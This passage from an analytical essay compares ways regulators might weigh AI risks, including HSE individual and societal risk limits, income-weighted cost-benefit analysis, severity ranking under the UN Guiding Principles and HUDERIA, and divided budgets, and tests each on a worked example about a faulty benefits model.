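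A newer survey, *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), measured something closer to Fleurbaey's concern. It found that 79% of participants were averse to risk in their own lives and 87% were averse to inequality in society. For 73%, the aversion to inequality was stronger. Some refused any gamble on society's behalf that involved death. These people would presumably reject both the spread failure and the correlated one, so their answers don't help a regulator who can prevent only one.

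#### Reasons for and against the aversion

Even a large majority could be mistaken. One explanation for the survey results is *psychophysical numbing*, the tendency to feel less about each additional death as the number grows. If people can't feel the difference between 100,000 deaths and 200,000, their indifference is weak evidence that the second 100,000 matter less.

Examples with only a few people suggest that it can be better or worse for deaths to happen together. The American president and vice president don't travel on the same plane, because the country needs at least one of them to survive. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must either fly on four separate planes or share one, knowing that one of the four planes is defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way. Schelling thought the family should fly together, because they would then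 have almost no chance of mourning one another.

In both cases, the timing of the deaths matters because of its effect on the survivors. A careful estimate of total harm already includes that effect, and each victim loses just as much whether they die alone or with a million others, so a further penalty for the size of the disaster needs a separate justification.

The case for special treatment is strongest for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. People who count future lives can add those lives to the total, so they don't need a separate aversion to catastrophes. Others give future people no weight but still think it much worse for everyone to die at once than for the same number to die in separate accidents. They need another reason, which might be the loss of everything people have built and hoped to pass on.

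## Rules that combine totals with protection for those most exposed

Regulators have had to make decisions about chemical plants, nuclear power and welfare while philosophers still disagree about how to rank risks. Some use rules that count total harm but also protect the people who would bear most of it. Governments could apply four such rules to AI: limits on individual and societal risk, income weights in cost-benefit analysis, ranking harms by severity, and budgets divided between kinds of risk.

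### Limits on individual and societal risk

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An unacceptable risk must be reduced or the activity must stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. A broadly acceptable risk usually needs no further action. Tolerable risks fall between the two, and operators must make them "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

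To use the framework, analysts need to know each person's yearly chance of death and how often accidents of different sizes happen.

| Risk | HSE's boundary |
|---|---|
| Death of a member of the public | unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of a worker | unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of either | broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
| One industrial accident that kills 50 or more people | intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

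HSE describes the top region as based on equity, because everyone has a right to some minimum level of protection, and the other two as based mainly on utility. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that analysts apply the individual limits to a hypothetical person at greatest risk. This protects small groups whose higher risk an average can hide. In the late 1990s, for example, the average Briton's yearly risk of dying from a gas accident was about 1 in 1.5 million, but tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a higher risk, and HSE took action against such landlords.

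The limit on large accidents comes from an *F-N curve*, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people against N. HSE fixed one point on it, using the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable for the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Its guidance for chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, extended the point into a line on which accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the line is

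F(N) = 0.01 ÷ N per year.

The limit is therefore 1 in 10,000 a year for accidents with at least 100 deaths, and 1 in 100 million for those with at least a million. If an accident always kills the same number of people and happens as often as the line allows, it causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, whether it kills 100 people or a million. A regulator averse to catastrophes would want a steeper line.

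#### The three failures under the limits

HSE's limits are yearly, so suppose the chances in the worked example are yearly too. Also suppose the deaths in the concentrated and spread failures happen one at a time, so the limits on accidents with many deaths don't apply to them.

| | Concentrated | Spread | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly risk | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
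| Compared with the public limit | 1,000 times over | exactly at the limit | exactly at the limit |
| Compared with the 50-death limit | does not apply | does not apply | half the limit |
| Compared with the extended line | does not apply | does not apply | 10,000 times over |

The concentrated failure is clearly unacceptable, and would be even if only one person faced that risk. Whether the correlated failure is acceptable depends on which version of the societal limit the regulator uses. The published limit allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, because it is the same for a million deaths as for 50. That risk is far above the extended line.

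The time period matters too. If the same chances covered ten years, each person's yearly risk from either the spread or the correlated failure would be about 1 in 100,000, well inside the tolerable region. The yearly risk from the concentrated failure would still be about 100 times the limit.

#### Where the limits fail

The boundaries apply only to deaths. A false welfare debt would not count unless it changed someone's chance of dying, although HSE considers other injuries when it compares costs and benefits. HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that the individual limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them.

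The societal limit has been weaker in practice. Under the withdrawn guidance, inspectors were not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, and HSE once estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the 50-death limit. The framework remains in use, and in June 2025 HSE said it was republishing it online and did not intend to change its principles.

Other regulators also set both kinds of limit. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* lists American rules for space launches, which cap the risk per launch at 1 in 10,000 for the public as a whole and 1 in a million for the most endangered person.

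#### Proposals for frontier AI

Several recent proposals would set limits like these for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr distinguished between societal and individual ways of valuing risk. In the individual way, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Starr thought democracies used a mixture of the two. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations are now setting limits that should come from democratic deliberation.

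*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) also calls for public deliberation, in this case about acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and reports that no major jurisdiction has set such rates. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that developers also mostly don't say how much harm is acceptable. Instead, they use capability thresholds, which trigger precautions when a model can do something dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 7% on setting a risk tolerance because the framework never stated one explicitly.

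Most of this work would do little to protect a small group. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose sorting AI systems by expected harm, which would not by itself cap any individual's risk. They consider damage to fundamental rights hard to quantify and suggest using scenarios for it instead. Ziosi and colleagues report that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) does propose thresholds for discrimination. Protecting particular people also has precedents. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

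The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests a limit for extinction risk between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He reasons from the 1 in 10 million yearly chance considered acceptable for a nuclear meltdown. Extending the British line to 8.2 billion deaths would give a far stricter limit of about 1 in 820 billion a year. But that figure deserves little weight, because HSE drew its limit from industrial sites and warns that it may not suit even burst dams or crowded stadiums.

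### Income weights in cost-benefit analysis

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar lost by a cleaner the same as a dollar lost by a banker. Income weights correct for this by multiplying each group's gains and losses by

w = (y ÷ m)^−ε,

where y is the group's median income, m is the national median, and ε measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. Analysts need to know the income of the people affected and choose a value for ε.

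The US Office of Management and Budget recommended this formula in its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on analysing regulations, and set ε at 1.4. For people on half the median income, the weight is 0.5^−1.4, or about 2.64. If a faulty benefits system takes $1,000 from each of them, analysts count each loss as $2,640. For people on twice the median income, the weight is 0.38, so the same loss counts as $380.

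Xie reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the recommendation survived public comment and appeared in the final version in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 circular, which has no such formula.

Britain has kept a version of the method. The 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, allowed analysts to use income weights with ε at 1.3 if they also showed the unweighted results. At half the median income, the weight is 2.46. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026*, the review behind the 2026 edition called for changes of emphasis and application, not an end to welfare-based cost-benefit analysis. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses a lower ε of 1.0 to compare present and future benefits, though it cites estimates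 of 1.3 and 1.5.

#### What the weights leave out

The weights rest on diminishing marginal utility, which utilitarians already take into account, so they don't give priority to the worse off in the prioritarian sense. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains that they are meant to make each recorded dollar represent the same amount of well-being, whoever gains or loses it. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) argues that analysts should use weights for this purpose but not to express a concern for how well-being is distributed.

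Two people with the same income get the same weight, even if one is seriously ill or has suffered years of discrimination. The weights also don't distinguish between the three failures. The 2023 guidance assumed that the higher weight on poor people's dollars exactly offsets the smaller sums they would pay for safety, so every death counts the same.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) objected that the weights make a value judgement look like a scientific result. That is a fair warning about presentation, but leaving the weights out is also a value judgement, since it sets every weight at 1. Another problem is that the weights become very high at very low incomes, as the Washington Center for Equitable Growth acknowledges. With ε at 1.4, a person on a tenth of the median income gets a weight of 25, and a person on a hundredth gets 631.

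For a small group, the main weakness is that the weighted losses are still added together. A $10,000 loss to someone on half the median income counts as about $26,400. A loss of $1 each for 27,000 people on the median income would outweigh it.

### Ranking harms by severity

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, take a different approach. A company that can't deal with all of its effects on human rights at once should start with the most severe, or with those that would become impossible to put right if it waited. It judges severity by three things:

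- *scale*, or how grave the harm is;
- *scope*, or how many people it affects;
- *irremediability*, or how far it is impossible to restore the victims to at least their earlier position.

A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone, so a company can't dismiss torture just because there is only one victim. The UN human rights office's guidance also gives severity more weight than likelihood, so a company shouldn't put off dealing with a possible killing just because it's unlikely. Cost matters less than in a cost-benefit analysis. The order only determines which harms the company deals with first, and it still has to deal with the rest later.

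The Principles are not legally binding, and they don't explain how to trade scale against scope. Two honest companies could disagree about whether it is worse to imprison ten innocent people for a year or to expose the medical records of a million. The emphasis on severity also probably puts the correlated failure first if likelihood comes second, which critics of AI safety may not expect. Every victim of the three failures dies, so scale and irremediability are the same, but the correlated failure could kill a million people instead of about 100.

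#### HUDERIA

HUDERIA is a method for assessing the effects of an AI system on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted it through its committee on AI in November 2024. Governments and companies can use it voluntarily. They work through four stages:

1. They examine the system and its setting to find out where it could affect people's rights.
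2. They identify the people it may affect and consult them.
3. They assess each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
4. They plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and how victims can get redress.

If the consultation is genuine, this process is likely to reveal who would be hurt, which a severity score summed over the whole population does not. Ziosi and colleagues report that organisations have few systematic ways to involve affected people and often neglect the ones that exist. They also find that frameworks of this kind do not specify which dimensions, such as fairness, privacy or safety, an organisation should assess.

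#### The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some users of high-risk AI to carry out an assessment of this kind. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before using the system, they must describe which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must also notify a regulator of the results. Article 27 does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses hiring software, although the Act classes such software as high-risk.

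The duty is law but doesn't apply yet, because the EU postponed it along with its other rules for these systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Some public bodies may have longer. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before the EU adopted the final text, gives 2 August 2030 as the expected deadline for high-risk systems used by public authorities.

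Article 27 doesn't require anyone to rank harms by severity, and it sets no level of harm above which a system can't be used. A welfare agency could correctly report that its model will hurt people with irregular earnings, describe a complaints process, and deploy the model. Other parts of the Act, or discrimination law, might still stop it.

### Dividing the budget

An agency or donor may be unsure which moral view is right, which philosophers call *moral uncertainty*. It can respond by dividing its money between views, or between the kinds of risk each view would put first. Open Philanthropy has called its version "worldview diversification". In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky described this as putting substantial resources behind each of several worldviews it found plausible, instead of giving everything to the one with the highest estimated return.

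A donor using this rule must choose the categories, the share for each, and a way to rank projects within each share. Some philosophers would set the shares in proportion to the donor's confidence in each moral theory. Someone who is 70% confident in utilitarianism and 30% confident in a claims-based view would spend $7 million of a $10 million budget on the largest totals and $3 million on the strongest individual claims.

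Dividing the budget prevents one very large estimate from determining how all of it is spent. On the main population estimate Greaves and MacAskill use, $100 spent on AI safety saves the equivalent of a trillion lives. A donor who gave that estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and who maximised expected value, would still expect the $100 to save the equivalent of 10 billion lives and would never buy a bednet. With a divided budget, the same donor might spend 1% on AI safety.

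Reserving money for one category of risk can mean saving fewer lives overall. Suppose $1 million saves one life in one category and ten lives in another. Reserving $5 million for the first saves five people, but moving that money to the second would save 50. A reserved share can also be too small to pay for anything useful, and a share set this year may no longer make sense after the risks change.

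Whether a reserve protects the victims of unjust AI depends largely on how the donor defines it. If the reserve is for "present harms" and its managers rank projects by total harm, they may spend all of it on a minor nuisance that affects millions. A reserve for "grave harm to individuals" would protect the victims better.

### One decision under all four rules

Suppose a country of 10 million people has $10 million to spend on AI risks this year. Three measures are available. Each costs $5 million and would completely prevent one harm, so the government can afford two.

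- **Benefits repair.** A faulty model is about to stop payments to 500 people who live on half the median income. Each would lose $10,000 and face a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying this year for lack of food or medicine.
- **Scam filter.** Chatbot scams will take $10 from each of 2 million people on the median income.
- **Pathogen safeguard.** There is a 1 in 50,000 chance this year that a model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 50,000 people chosen effectively at random.

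If a death counts as $10 million, the scam causes $20 million of expected harm and the pathogen $10 million. The faulty model causes $7.5 million, of which $5 million is lost payments and $2.5 million is expected deaths. Ranking by total harm therefore leaves the 500 claimants without help.

**Risk limits.** Each claimant's risk is five times HSE's limit for the public, so the government must repair the system or switch it off. The pathogen gives each person a risk of 1 in 10 million, and its chance of killing 50 or more people is a tenth of the published limit. But its risk is 100 times what the extended line allows, which is 50,000 deaths no more than once in 5 million years. A government that uses the extended line would fund the measures against these two risks and leave out the scam filter.

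Under **income weights**, the claimants' lost payments count as $13.2 million, and adding the expected deaths brings the total to $15.7 million. The repair then ranks behind the scam filter and ahead of the pathogen safeguard.

**Severity.** Losing the money for food and medicine is much worse than losing $10, and some of the harm may be irreversible. The pathogen would kill 50,000 people. The government funds both the repair and the pathogen safeguard, but if it could afford only one, it would probably choose the safeguard.

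A **divided budget** could reserve half of the money for the largest total and half for grave harm to individuals who can already be identified. The scam filter and the repair would then each get $5 million. If the budget were instead split equally between present harms and future catastrophes, each ranked by total, the scam filter and the pathogen safeguard would each get $5 million.

We can test how dependable this protection is by changing the numbers in two ways. The faulty model could affect 300 people instead of 500, or it could affect 500 people but put nobody's life at risk.

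| Rule | Does the repair get funded? | With 300 claimants | With no risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm | no | no | no |
| Risk limits, with the extended line | yes | yes | no |
| Income weights | yes | no | yes |
| Severity first | yes | yes | yes |
| Budget split between totals and grave individual harm | yes | yes | yes |
| Budget split between present harms and catastrophes | no | no | no |

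With 300 claimants, the weighted loss falls to about $9.4 million, just below the pathogen's $10 million. Each claimant is hurt as badly as before but loses protection because the group is smaller, so small groups can't rely on income weights. An individual risk limit protects a group of any size, but only against death. Severity ranking covers more kinds of harm, though catastrophes can push the group down the list. A reserved budget helps if its purpose fits the group's harm and the share is big enough. If the reserve for grave individual harm were $4 million instead of $5 million, the claimants would have to wait until next year for funding.

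The claimants would be safest with an individual limit that also covered loss of income. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes acceptable failure rates, which could serve this purpose if regulators set them for the people most at risk rather than for the average person. Suppose a million people claim benefits, and all 500 errors affect the 2,000 claimants with irregular earnings. The average error rate is 1 in 2,000, which might look acceptable, but the rate for claimants with irregular earnings is 1 in 4.
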